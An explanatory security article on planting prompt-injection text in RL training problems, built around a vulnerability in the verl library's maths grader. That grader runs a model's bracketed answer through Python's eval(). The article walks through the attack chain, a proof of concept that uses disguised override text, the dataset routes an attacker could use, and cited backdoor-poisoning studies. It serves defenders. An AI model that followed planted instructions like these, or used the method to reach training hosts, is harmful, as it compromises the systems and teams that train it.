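# Prompt injection through training data as an attack on AI training systems

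## What does it mean to attack a training system through its problems?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known result. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers quickly and cheaply.

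Training of this kind needs a large supply of problems, and few organisations write all of their own, which gives outsiders an opening. Someone who can add text to a problem can include an instruction to the model that will try to solve it. If the model follows the instruction, its answer contains a string that the outsider chose, and that answer goes to the scoring software. If the software runs the string as code, the outsider has reached a machine inside the training system without stealing a password or accessing the model's weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 23 April 2026, describes a scoring flaw of this sort in verl, a widely used training library.

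### From a maths problem to a reward

verl is an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models that began at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The project lists Alibaba's Qwen team, Microsoft Research, Amazon and LinkedIn among its adopters and contributors. Its documentation is detailed enough to follow a single problem all the way through.

The worked example in verl's *Quickstart* comes from GSM8K, a public collection of elementary-school maths problems. Katy makes coffee with teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 7:13, and uses 120 teaspoons and cups in total. How many teaspoons of sugar did she use? Sugar makes up 7/20 of the total, so the answer is 42.

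This problem is one row in the dataset. According to verl's *Prepare Data (Parquet) for Post-Training*, a row has five fields, including the prompt, the reference answer (which the software compares with the model's answer) and the name of the dataset, which also determines the scoring function. A copy of the preparation script on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, places the question in a message with the role of "user". The model therefore receives the question about Katy's coffee exactly as it would receive a question typed by a person.

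A single controller process runs the job. According to verl's architecture notes of January 2026, it schedules the generation of answers, triggers the scoring and dispatches the training. It takes a batch of rows and passes the prompts to rollout servers, programs that hold a copy of the model on graphics processors and generate text. Each answer is called a rollout. The rollout servers may share processors with the training workers, which adjust the model's weights, or run on separate machines.

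The next component is the grader, the software that turns a rollout into a reward. For GSM8K, the model has to put its final answer after four hash signs. Regular expressions (text-matching patterns) extract this answer from the rollout and the correct answer from the stored solution, and the grader compares the two. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if the model's answer is wrong or missing.

Where the grader runs matters for security. verl's simplest reward manager, the component that calls the scoring function, scores answers one at a time inside the controller process. The newer default, described in Ding's *Reward Loop*, spreads the work across reward workers launched on every node, or machine, in the job. Scoring can also run in a separate process, which Ding recommends for processor-heavy calculations. Unless someone restricts it, a separate process normally has the same files, credentials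 and network access as the program that started it, so it is not a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach. In all three arrangements, the grader runs on a training host, a machine that belongs to the training job.

The training software then turns the rewards into changes in the weights. One common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains, the model produces several rollouts for the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Suppose eight rollouts attempt Katy's problem and three arrive at 42. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each correct rollout is 0.625 above it and each wrong one is 0.375 below. In the usual form of the method, the software divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get each rollout's "advantage".

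$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. The training workers raise the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lower that of the others. The rollout servers receive the new weights, and the controller fetches the next batch. (The *Quickstart* itself uses an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. The grading step is the same.)

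### Four links from a dataset to a training host

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model depart from its developer's instructions. The user types this text in a direct prompt injection, while in an indirect one somebody else hides it in material the model will read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, among other systems. They argued that an application that feeds outside documents to a model is close to running a stranger's program.

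The weakness is that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST compares this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. An instruction planted in a training problem is an indirect prompt injection, and it is if anything harder for the model to notice than one in a web page. An assistant that fetches a web page can mark the text as coming from a tool, but the training problem is the user's message, and no boundary within it separates the maths from anything a stranger added.

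For the attack to work, four things have to happen in order.

The attacker has to get the text into the dataset, either by writing a new row or by altering an existing one, and the row has to get through any selection and cleaning the training team does.

The attack works only if the model obeys the injected instruction. If Katy's problem included an instruction to put the word BANANA after the four hash signs, a model might ignore it and write 42, mention it and then write 42, or write BANANA.

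The grader has to accept the output, meaning that the string must get through the extraction step and any format checks and reach the part of the program where it can do harm. The grader doesn't have to mark it correct. A pattern that extracts only digits would discard BANANA here.

Finally, the attack needs a sink, a point in the program where something executes or obeys text instead of treating it as data. A grader that only compares BANANA with 42 has no sink, so it finds a mismatch and awards 0. If the grader passes the extracted text to the Python interpreter, the interpreter is a sink. BANANA would cause an error because no variable has that name, but a string of valid Python would run. A grader can also be a language model, called an LLM judge, which might follow instructions in the text it grades.

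ZAST.AI, which reported the verl flaw, described this same sequence in its submission to VulDB, a public vulnerability database (*Bytedance verl &lt;=0.7.0 Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026). In this sequence, an instruction in the training data gets the model to write the attacker's string, a maths grader extracts the string, and a function executes it.

Every link is necessary, so a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. The second link is a poor one to rely on, though, because the training loop gives the attacker many attempts at it, and one compliant rollout is enough. If the model obeyed with probability $q$ on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1-(1-q)^n$. For illustration, a $q$ of 1 per cent, eight rollouts per problem and the *Quickstart*'s fifteen passes through the dataset would give 120 attempts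 and a chance of about 70 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and the weights change during training. Where BANANA earns 0 and other rollouts in the group earn 1, training will even push the model away from complying, though a model that rarely complies can still do so once.

### How it differs from poisoning the model

Most research on malicious training data concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is a special case in which the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. NIST gives the example of a model that learns to stop refusing requests when it sees a certain phrase, and notes that such attacks may require poisoning only a small share of the dataset. A separate, older danger is a dataset that runs code when someone loads it, because it comes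 with a loading script or uses a file format that can contain executable instructions.

| Attack | What it attacks | When it takes effect | What must go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | The training host, by way of the grader | When the grader scores a compliant rollout, possibly the very first | The model obeys text in a problem, and the grader executes or obeys the result |
| Data poisoning | The model's behaviour | After training on the altered data has changed the weights | Altered examples get past filtering and change what the model learns |
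| Backdoor | The model's behaviour when a trigger is present | After training, once an input contains the trigger | The model learns the trigger, and later tests and training neither reveal nor remove it |
| Dataset that runs code when loaded | The machine that opens the dataset | At loading, before a model reads any row | The loading software runs code that came with the data |

The second column matters most to anyone investigating an incident. Poisoning damages the model, so a team can look for it by testing the model and remove it by restoring earlier weights. A planted instruction may leave the model undamaged, in which case tests of its behaviour would find nothing, and discarding the weights would not remove an intruder from the machines.

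The attack can reach the grader before the model has learned anything from training. In Zhang's *HybridFlow Programming Guide*, the training loop is a short program that generates answers, computes rewards, computes advantages and then updates the model, so the grader processes every rollout in the first batch while the model still has its starting weights. With a rule-based grader, the exposure comes even earlier, since Ding describes scoring each rollout as soon as it is finished, without waiting for the rest of the batch. The attack needs a model that already follows instructions, but developers commonly start from one. verl's example starts with a small instruction-tuned model.

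The attack may not need a training step. verl has a setting that tests the model on held-out problems before training begins. The *Quickstart* switches this setting off, but with it on, an instruction planted in the test file could reach the grader during that initial test.

This attack does not fit neatly into the existing classifications. NIST treats control over training data as the capability behind poisoning, and treats indirect prompt injection as something that happens to models in use. A planted instruction combines the two, because the attacker needs access to the training data but the attack happens while the model is answering a question. In this respect, a training rollout is the same as a reply to a customer. A team that thinks of its dataset only as something the model learns from can easily overlook that the model also reads it as a prompt.

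### Why a rollout deserves no more trust than its problem

Programmers know not to execute untrusted text, but a rollout does not look untrusted because the team's own model generates it on the team's own hardware, and it reaches the grader as an ordinary variable in the team's own program. In verl, the reward manager decodes the model's output into a string and passes it to the scoring function with the reference answer. Nothing attached to the string records which dataset influenced it.

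The same file offers an optional time limit for scoring because, according to a comment, a long, degenerate answer can tie up the pattern matching and block the whole training loop. The limit is a sensible precaution against a malfunctioning model, but it does little against an adversary who picks the model's words, since harmful code can finish quickly.

Security researchers have a method for this kind of mistake, called information-flow control. The program attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as it processes the data. A source is a point where data enters, and "tainted" data is data that an untrusted source has influenced. Before data reaches a sink, the program checks the label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied the method to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The simplest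 scheme has two levels, trusted (**T**) and untrusted (**U**). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the rule for combining them: if a value $z$ derives from $x$ and $y$, its label is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where the "join" $\sqcup$ yields **U** as soon as either input is **U**. For Katy's problem, the formatting instructions come from the training team and count as **T**. The problem came from a public dataset and counts as **U**. The rollout is therefore **U**, however good the model is. Trust in the model does not change the result: *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes a trusted planning model and still labels what the model produces according to what it has read.

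The model worked out 42 instead of copying it from the problem, and most of what a model writes is its own wording. That is a reason for more caution, because it makes the problem's influence harder to trace. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) observes that traditional tracking tools follow values as a program moves them about in memory, whereas a language model may paraphrase, summarise or translate an attacker's text, leaving nothing to match. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents, allows no step to raise the trust level of its inputs, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

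The strict rule causes problems for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes one called label explosion: when every output inherits the labels of everything the model read, soon everything has every label and the labels stop being useful. An agent often has to act on what it reads, so blocking all tainted actions would make it useless. The rule is much easier to apply to a maths grader, which has to produce a number and can compare an untrusted string with 42 without treating the string as trusted. Labelling every rollout as untrusted therefore barely limits such a grader.

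The rule also covers the rest of the row. Whoever wrote the problem may also have written the reference answer, and the grader processes both. If the team downloads training-ready rows instead of building them with its own script, the same person may also have filled in the dataset name, which determines the scoring function.

At a sink, the program has to refuse data whose trust level is too low. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which a program that has read from an untrusted website stops with an error if it then tries to write to a sink that requires the user's level of trust. Some graders cannot refuse untrusted data, because they grade code and can only check it by running it. The code in the rollout is still untrusted, so the grader should run it in a sandbox isolated from the training job's files and credentials.

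## How did a maths grader come to run what the model wrote?

The grader for Katy's coffee problem only compares numbers, so it has no sink. verl has other graders for harder mathematics, where the right answer may be a fraction, a formula or a matrix, and CVE-2026-6878 is a flaw in one of them. The faulty function, math_equal() in prime_math/grader.py, checks whether two answers that look different mean the same thing.

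### Why a grader compares meanings and not characters

Language models write the same answer in many ways. Hugging Face's *e3 math easy*, a dataset of training problems with sampled answers and their grades, includes a question about the distance between a hyperbola's vertices. The reference answer is 6√11. Among the recorded answers, 38 put a space between the 6 and the code for the root sign and 4 left it out, and all 42 received full marks. A grader that compared answers character by character would have failed the four without the space.

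If a grader rejects a correct answer because of its notation, training could push the model away from correct reasoning, so developers write graders that tolerate differences in notation. To allow for percentages, one grader on Hugging Face can accept a number that equals the reference answer, a hundredth of it, or a hundred times it.

Matrices are harder. Another problem in *e3 math easy* asks for the inverse of

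$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -4 \\ -3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and asks for the zero matrix if no inverse exists. The determinant is 6 × 2 − (−4) × (−3) = 0, so there is no inverse and the answer is a two-by-two matrix of zeros. In LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for typesetting, the model would open the matrix with `\begin{pmatrix}`, put an ampersand between entries and a double backslash between rows, and close it with `\end{pmatrix}`. In the style of a Python list it would write `[ [0, 0], [0, 0] ]`. Both are correct, and they have almost nothing in common except the zeros.

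A program can reconcile the two by treating them as text throughout. The percentage-tolerant grader does this in one direction, rewriting the reference answer to match if the model's answer uses the pmatrix notation and the reference answer doesn't. A different math_equal(), in a user's upload to Hugging Face, can strip the outer brackets from two bracketed answers, split what remains at the commas and compare the pieces pair by pair. It would split `[1+1, 3]` into "1+1" and "3" without running either.

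verl's grader took a shortcut. It handed the model's answer to Python, which already knows how to turn a bracketed string into a list.

### From the extracted answer to eval()

Maths graders commonly extract an answer from the response, then compare it with the expected one. NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a page of documentation for training environments, has a short example. The program finds the last `\boxed{` in the response, counts opening and closing braces until they balance, and passes the string between them to a comparison function along with the expected answer. The extraction step does not check whether the string is mathematics.

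In verl, match_answer() extracts the model's answer and math_equal() compares it with the reference answer. According to ZAST.AI's summary in VulDB, the faulty branch of math_equal() runs when the reference answer is a matrix, which the program recognises by the text `\begin{pmatrix}`, and the model's answer starts with `[` and ends with `]`. The function then passes the model's answer to Python's eval() without cleaning the string or using a sandbox.

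eval() takes a string, treats it as a Python expression and returns the expression's value. The examples in Real Python's *Python's eval()* are sums: "5 + 4" gives 9, and "(5 + 7) * 2" gives 24. This is convenient for a grader, as a few harmless answers show.

| Model's answer | What eval() does with it |
|---|---|
| `[ [0, 0], [0, 0] ]` | Returns a list of two rows, ready for comparison |
| `[1+1, 3]` | Does the addition and returns a list containing 2 and 3 |
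| `[1/2, 3]` | Does the division and returns a list containing 0.5 and 3 |
| `[print("hello"), 3]` | Prints "hello" on the training host and returns a list containing an empty value and 3 |

The first three rows are presumably what the programmer had in mind, although even here eval() does more than it should by finishing arithmetic that the model left undone. The last row shows the vulnerability. It is also a valid Python list, but its first entry is a function call, which eval() has to run to get its value. Printing a word is harmless, but eval() would also run a call that reads a file or opens a network connection, with whatever permissions the grader has.

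*ByteDance verl CVE-2026-6878* (2026), an analysis by the security company ZeroPath, reproduces the lines in question, which call eval() twice. The first call checks whether the result is a list, and the second stores the result. The check comes too late to stop the string from running, because Python has to run it to determine the type of the result. The last row of the table would also pass the check, so "hello" would appear twice. The grader should then treat the answer like any other wrong one and give it a reward of 0, which a training team would not notice among thousands of rewards.

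The two conditions also offer little protection. Square brackets are an ordinary way to write a matrix, so they aren't suspicious. The condition on the reference answer matters more, but how much depends on what the attacker can change. Someone who contributes whole rows can supply a matrix as the reference answer, even an incorrect one, because eval() runs before any comparison. Someone who can change only the wording of questions would need a question whose stored answer is already a matrix.

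The row must also reach this grader. Unless the team supplies its own scoring function, verl uses a default one that chooses a grader by the dataset's name. JackyChunKit's *upload_model / __init__.py*, a Hugging Face user's copy of an older version of this function, sends GSM8K to its own simple grader and the MATH dataset to another. It sends six sources to prime_math. Their names all begin with "numina", and the endings suggest olympiads, American competitions, Chinese school mathematics, an online problem-solving forum and synthetic problems. If the function doesn't recognise a name, it raises an error.

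So a team that trained on the Numina sources with default settings would have used math_equal() without choosing to, while a team that trained only on GSM8K would never have called it. A custom scoring function could also import the same file. For an existing dataset, a team can estimate its exposure by counting the rows that go to prime_math and have a matrix as the reference answer. This count relies on the dataset names in the rows being correct.

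The default setup Ding describes spreads scoring across the job's machines. An attacker would not get to choose which machine scored a rollout, but several compliant rollouts could be scored on several machines.

### What ZAST.AI demonstrated

ZAST.AI published a written report, a video and a script that triggers the flaw. ZeroPath describes the script step by step, but labels its page as completely AI-generated and warns that it may contain errors. Its account of the code path matches the summary ZAST.AI gave VulDB, and the model, verl version and proof file it names match ZAST.AI's report. The fallback described below and the issue number in the timeline come only from ZeroPath.

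The script starts Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, and loads Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions and small enough for a good desktop machine. It then sends the model planted text in several forms. One is disguised as an override of the system's instructions, another is disguised as a maths problem, and a third gives examples of the desired response. All are meant to make the model finish with a bracketed answer that contains the script's command.

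Next, the script passes the model's response to match_answer() and the extracted string to math_equal(), with a matrix as the reference answer. The command is harmless and writes a line of text to a file in a temporary directory. Finally, the script looks for the file and checks its contents. If the file is there, the grader ran the command. ZAST.AI ran the test on a Mac with verl 0.7.0.

If the model refuses or garbles every version of the planted text, the script itself supplies the sentence the model was meant to produce and feeds it to the grader. ZeroPath presents this as a way to confirm the fault in eval() whether or not the injection works.

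This is conclusive evidence about the grader, because verl's own code, in the published 0.7.0 release, executed a string that met the two conditions. The result does not depend on which model, if any, wrote the string, and anyone with a copy of that release could repeat it.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence about the model. Because of the fallback, the proof file alone doesn't show that Qwen obeyed the planted text. ZeroPath doesn't report how many attempts the script made, how many succeeded or which form of the text worked best, so the success rate is unknown. Even a high rate would apply only to one mid-sized model and to text whose writers could revise it until it worked.

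ZeroPath overstates the exploit by calling it "end to end". The script sends its text to Ollama and calls the two grading functions directly. It does not load a poisoned dataset into verl, generate answers on verl's rollout servers or train anything. A poisoned row in a real dataset would also have to get past any cleaning the team does, and the model would see it along with the team's own formatting instructions. Despite these gaps, the grading functions are the same ones that a training run calls.

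### From submission to publication

ZAST.AI submitted the flaw to VulDB on 2 April 2026. VulDB accepted the submission on 22 April and created its public entry within minutes. Lutra Security's copy of the CVE record shows that VulDB also assigned the CVE number, reserving it on 22 April and publishing it on 23 April. GitHub published its advisory about 15 minutes after the US National Vulnerability Database published the flaw, and GitHub's reviewers checked the advisory a week later, on 30 April.

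The maker of a product normally has a say in this process. According to ZeroPath, ByteDance had been able to assign CVE numbers for its own products since 13 January 2026. VulDB's *ByteDance verl up to 0.7.0 prime_math/grader.py math_equal sandbox* states that ByteDance was notified early and did not respond.

VulDB does not identify "the vendor". This matters because verl moved to a separate project account, verl-project, in January 2026, so a message to ByteDance might not have reached the people who maintain the code. ZeroPath also points to a public report, issue 5331 in the project's tracker, which was still open when ZeroPath wrote.

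If that number is right, the maintainers had public notice before VulDB did. GitHub numbers issues and proposed code changes in one sequence, and the release notes for verl 0.7.1, whose files date from 16 March, already include change 5487. Somebody must therefore have opened issue 5331 before then, which would have been at least two weeks before the submission to VulDB and more than five weeks before publication.

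When the entry appeared, a working demonstration was public, but no fixed version had been released. VulDB listed no known countermeasure and suggested replacing verl with another product, which is impractical for a team in the middle of a training run.

### Which versions have the flaw

Vulnerability databases differ on which versions are affected. VulDB and INCIBE list versions up to 0.7.0, the version ZAST.AI tested. GitHub's reviewed advisory and GitLab's advisory extend the range to 0.7.1. The open-source vulnerability database OSV republishes GitHub's advisory as *GHSA-h57c-v2v3-5v3v* (2026). Mend.io's database lists 0.7.1 as the fixed version. Snyk's *Eval Injection Affecting verl package, versions [0,]* (2026) covers every version.

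| Database | Affected versions | Fixed version | Type of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | Up to 0.7.0 | None known | Privileges and access control (CWE-265, CWE-264) |
| INCIBE | Up to 0.7.0 | Not stated | Privileges and access control (CWE-264) |
| OSV, from GitHub | Up to 0.7.1 | None listed | Eval injection (CWE-95) |
| GitLab | Up to 0.7.1 | None available | Eval injection (CWE-95) |
| Mend.io | Before 0.7.1 | 0.7.1 | Eval injection (CWE-95) |
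| Snyk | All | None | Eval injection (CWE-95) |

The evidence favours GitHub and GitLab over Mend.io. GitLab's advisory links to the grader file in version 0.7.1. ZeroPath adds that the project's main branch, the current development code, was also vulnerable at the time of the initial analysis. Mend.io's description still has the original wording, "up to 0.7.0", and its recommendation to upgrade to 0.7.1 may be based only on the assumption that the next release fixed the flaw. A team that followed that recommendation probably still has the flaw.

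The last column of the table uses the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. VulDB describes the flaw as a "sandbox" issue and files it under privileges, which is odd, since ZAST.AI's complaint was that the grader had no sandbox at all. Eval injection, in which a program passes outside text to a function such as eval() without first making it harmless, fits the code exactly. Because of this difference, someone who searches VulDB for code injection flaws in training software could miss this one.

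### What later releases changed

No entry in the verl 0.8.0 changelog mentions a fix to the prime_math grader or its use of eval(), but the entries are only a line long, so one with a vague title could include a fix. The two entries on maths grading are about math_verify, a separate grader. One disabled a timer that had made scoring fail silently, and the other restored a time limit by running the check in a separate process.

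Snyk's *verl@0.9.0* still listed the vulnerability in late August 2026, with no fixed version. This is weak evidence that 0.9.0 is vulnerable, because Snyk's range of affected versions starts at zero and has no upper end. Each new release therefore counts as vulnerable until somebody edits the entry, whatever the code contains. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3402* (2026), a July 2026 advisory for Python packages, gives 0.7.1 as the last affected version. That is weak evidence that 0.8.0 is safe, because the advisory repeats the text of GitHub's and also names no fixed version.

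verl 0.9.1 was the current release in November 2026, and its project page does not mention the flaw. None of the advisories documents a fix in 0.8.0, 0.9.0 or 0.9.1, and none documents an inspection of the 0.9.1 grader that found the fault still there. Until one of those exists, a team using prime_math should assume that its version is affected.

The team can check its own installation by opening prime_math/grader.py and searching for eval(). It should read the whole file, because ZeroPath reports a second unsafe evaluation in handle_pi() that fixing only the matrix comparison would leave in place.

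## How could planted text get into a training dataset?

ZAST.AI's script gave its planted text directly to a model. A real attacker would first have to get the text into a dataset, and ZAST.AI doesn't explain how in its submission to VulDB. Training teams take problems from public hubs, shared libraries of training environments, scraped websites, and companies that sell data. Outsiders may be able to add text to each of these sources.

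| Route | Who can write | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset hub | Anyone can publish a new dataset; the owner controls changes to an existing one | The owner, then whoever downloads it |
| Environment hub | Anyone can publish under their own name | Automatic tests, and human reviewers in some cases |
| Scraped website | Anyone with an account on the site | Moderators, then whoever compiles the dataset |
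| Data supplier | Staff and contractors, and anyone who breaks in | The supplier, then the customer |

In each incident below, an attacker or a researcher reached or came close to a place that training data passes through. None of the incidents involved an instruction planted in a training problem, though that remains possible.

### Public datasets and shared environments

Anyone with an account can publish a dataset on Hugging Face, and nobody has to approve its contents first. Getting a training team to use it is harder. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) covers 2,406 datasets used by applications built on language models, and 72.8 per cent of them had ten downloads or fewer. A stranger's new dataset would probably do no better. Planted text in a dataset that people already use is the more serious possibility. An attacker could add it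 through a stolen account or a contribution that the owner accepts without reading closely.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes an intruder that used a malicious dataset to break into the company's systems. The dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. This was the older kind of attack, in which loading a dataset runs code, so it didn't depend on a model following planted instructions. Someone with that much access might have been able to alter other people's datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public ones.

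A newer way to share problems is through environments, which package a set of problems with the code that runs and scores the model's attempts. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, opened a public registry for environments in August 2025 (*Environments Hub*, 2025). Two months later, its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 crowdsourced environments and evaluations, with more than 80 reviewed implementations. The company offered bounties of $100 to $500 for tasks that anyone could attempt, and was already training its INTELLECT-3 model on community contributions. OpenEnv, another shared library, also invites outside contributions, under a technical committee that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

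The registry's user guide, Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub*, lists three automatic checks on each upload: a code style check, a test that the environment loads, and a small evaluation to confirm that rollouts finish. The guide's sample configuration evaluates five problems with two rollouts each. These are sensible tests of whether an environment works, but they would be unlikely to include one bad row among thousands.

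A malicious author on such a registry would hardly need a planted instruction, though. Prime Intellect distributes environments as Python packages, so a team that installs one already runs its author's code. Planted text matters more when an honest author has copied problems from somewhere else. A reviewer could read all of that author's code, find nothing wrong, and still let through a row containing planted text.

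### Scraped sites and data suppliers

Many of the mathematics problems used in reinforcement learning were first posted on public websites. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,450,827 training problems back to their origins and attributed nearly all of them to 20 sources. A problem-solving forum supplied 107,244 and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 97,025. Members of the public write the posts on both, and together they account for about 14 per cent of the total. By default, verl sends forum problems in the Numina collection to prime_math, the grader with the eval() flaw.

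*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to attack a dataset through the websites behind it. The first applies to image datasets that consist of links and captions, with the images left on their original sites. In the ten datasets studied, some of those sites' domain names had expired, so anyone could buy one and serve different images to everybody who downloaded the dataset afterwards. For 60 dollars, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 images. The second attack targets Wikipedia's official snapshots. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. The edit would stay in the snapshot even after a moderator had removed it from the site.

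The researchers told the maintainers, who added integrity checks to six of the ten datasets. These checks compare each download with a fingerprint of the original. Maths datasets are less exposed to the expired-domain trick because their rows normally contain the text itself. But integrity checks don't detect text that was already bad when somebody scraped it.

Text planted in a forum post would also be slow to reach a training dataset, because a new scrape would have to collect it first. Huang and colleagues found that few datasets add new material. Most are reworked versions of the same older collections.

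Planting text through a data supplier is harder, but the supplier's customers are more valuable targets. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data, confirmed a breach in spring 2026. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. The attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) describes exposed customer data and training information. These accounts describe theft and don't mention altered training data. Attackers who can read a supplier's files don't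 necessarily have the access to change what it delivers.

In one scenario, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who poses as a data provider and sells recordings of an AI agent at work, a few of which contain a hidden trigger and a harmful action. Those few recordings were enough to make the trained agent leak confidential information in more than 80 per cent of tests. The experiment starts after the customer has accepted the data, so it measures the damage a dishonest supplier could do, not how likely a customer is to encounter one.

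### Why one row can be enough

Because one compliant rollout is enough, a single planted row can do the whole job, whatever the rest of the dataset contains.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) describes rows that contain both the prompt and whatever the scoring code needs, such as the reference answer or a set of tests. One contributor can therefore write the instruction and also supply the matrix that verl's condition requires. That contributor has more control than someone who posts a question on a forum for others to answer.

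It takes far more than one row to change a model's behaviour. The best-known figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models process). The researchers aimed to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

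The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, found a similar number for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using the verl training library. Their attacker supplies problems and reference answers but cannot change the grader. They added 200 poisoned rows to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. After training on the maths set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 67.1 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, up from 13.9 per cent before training.

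Those 250 documents and 200 rows measure how much repetition a model needs to learn something new. A planted instruction needs no repetition because it relies on an ability the model already has. But "one row" is only the smallest number that could work, while the two studies' figures come from experiments. The number of rows an attacker would need in practice depends on how often models comply and how many planted rows survive until training.

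### What happens to a row before training

Teams rarely train on a dataset exactly as they found it. Ordinary preparation, even without a deliberate search for injections, can remove a planted row, keep it or duplicate it.

Deduplication removes repeated problems. The simplest method, which Huang and colleagues used as their first pass, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each prompt and looks for matches. Adding an instruction to a problem changes its hash, so this method treats the altered copy as new. Comparing meanings would match the two copies, but the instruction would stay in the dataset if the team kept the altered one. Deduplication reliably reduces a hundred identical planted rows to one. This helps less than it would against a backdoor, because a single planted row may be enough for prompt injection.

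Difficulty filtering removes problems that the model finds too easy or too hard. For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues had a small model attempt each maths problem eight times and used its success rate to drop the easy ones. During training, another filter discarded problems that the model always solved or always failed. The model would probably always fail a planted problem with a nonsensical question or a wrong reference answer, so this filter would remove it. A sound problem with an added instruction might have an ordinary success rate and pass both filters.

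To find out how hard a problem is, the team has to show it to a model and grade the answers, which are the steps that the attack exploits. If the filtering software uses a vulnerable grader, the planted string can run before training begins, possibly on a machine that nobody thinks of as part of the training system. By the time the filter rejects a row, the string in it may already have run.

Some teams check quality before difficulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with 14,399 environments, rejected those that failed a rubric applied by GPT-5.4 judges, and then removed those that a capable model could not solve. About 3,500 remained. A judge that reads the whole problem might well notice an instruction unrelated to the task, but the judge is also a model, so the planted text could influence it too.

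People who inspect a dataset by hand are likely to miss planted text because they read so few of the rows. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 to 50 rows from each dataset to work out its format. A random sample of 50 rows from DeepMath-103K, which has about 103,000, has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any particular row. Huang and colleagues also found that a single dataset may attach several differently worded formatting instructions to its problems, so an instruction in a row isn't unusual in itself. Removing these standard instructions could also remove some planted text.

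Rewriting a dataset can remove planted text or preserve it. Eurus-2-RL-Data contains multiple-choice questions from a Numina collection that were rewritten as open-ended ones, and many later datasets include the rewritten versions. A model doing this kind of rewriting might drop a planted instruction as irrelevant, or it might copy the instruction into the new version, which later users would then assume had been cleaned.

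Mixing datasets spreads rows most widely. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular datasets back through their sources and found a family tree of 430 datasets. Maths datasets had the longest chains of sources, and 13 datasets drew directly on NuminaMath. Mixing can also duplicate rows. In open-instruct-v1, a general-purpose collection, 46.48 per cent of the rows were redundant because its makers had included both a dataset and a larger one that already contained it. Each extra copy of a planted row would give the attack more chances to work.

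Researchers have traced benchmark questions from one dataset to another, though nobody has yet done so for a planted instruction. Test questions from public benchmarks are supposed to stay out of training data, and teams have good reason to remove them. Huang and colleagues still found 36,148 of them in the datasets they examined, many differing from the originals only in formatting. Li and colleagues found that the dataset Caco-1.3M contained 37.95 per cent of the questions in the Omni-MATH benchmark. The questions came in with older datasets, and Caco-1.3M's makers had never added the benchmark themselves. A planted row could probably spread the same way, since these questions spread even though people actively look for them.

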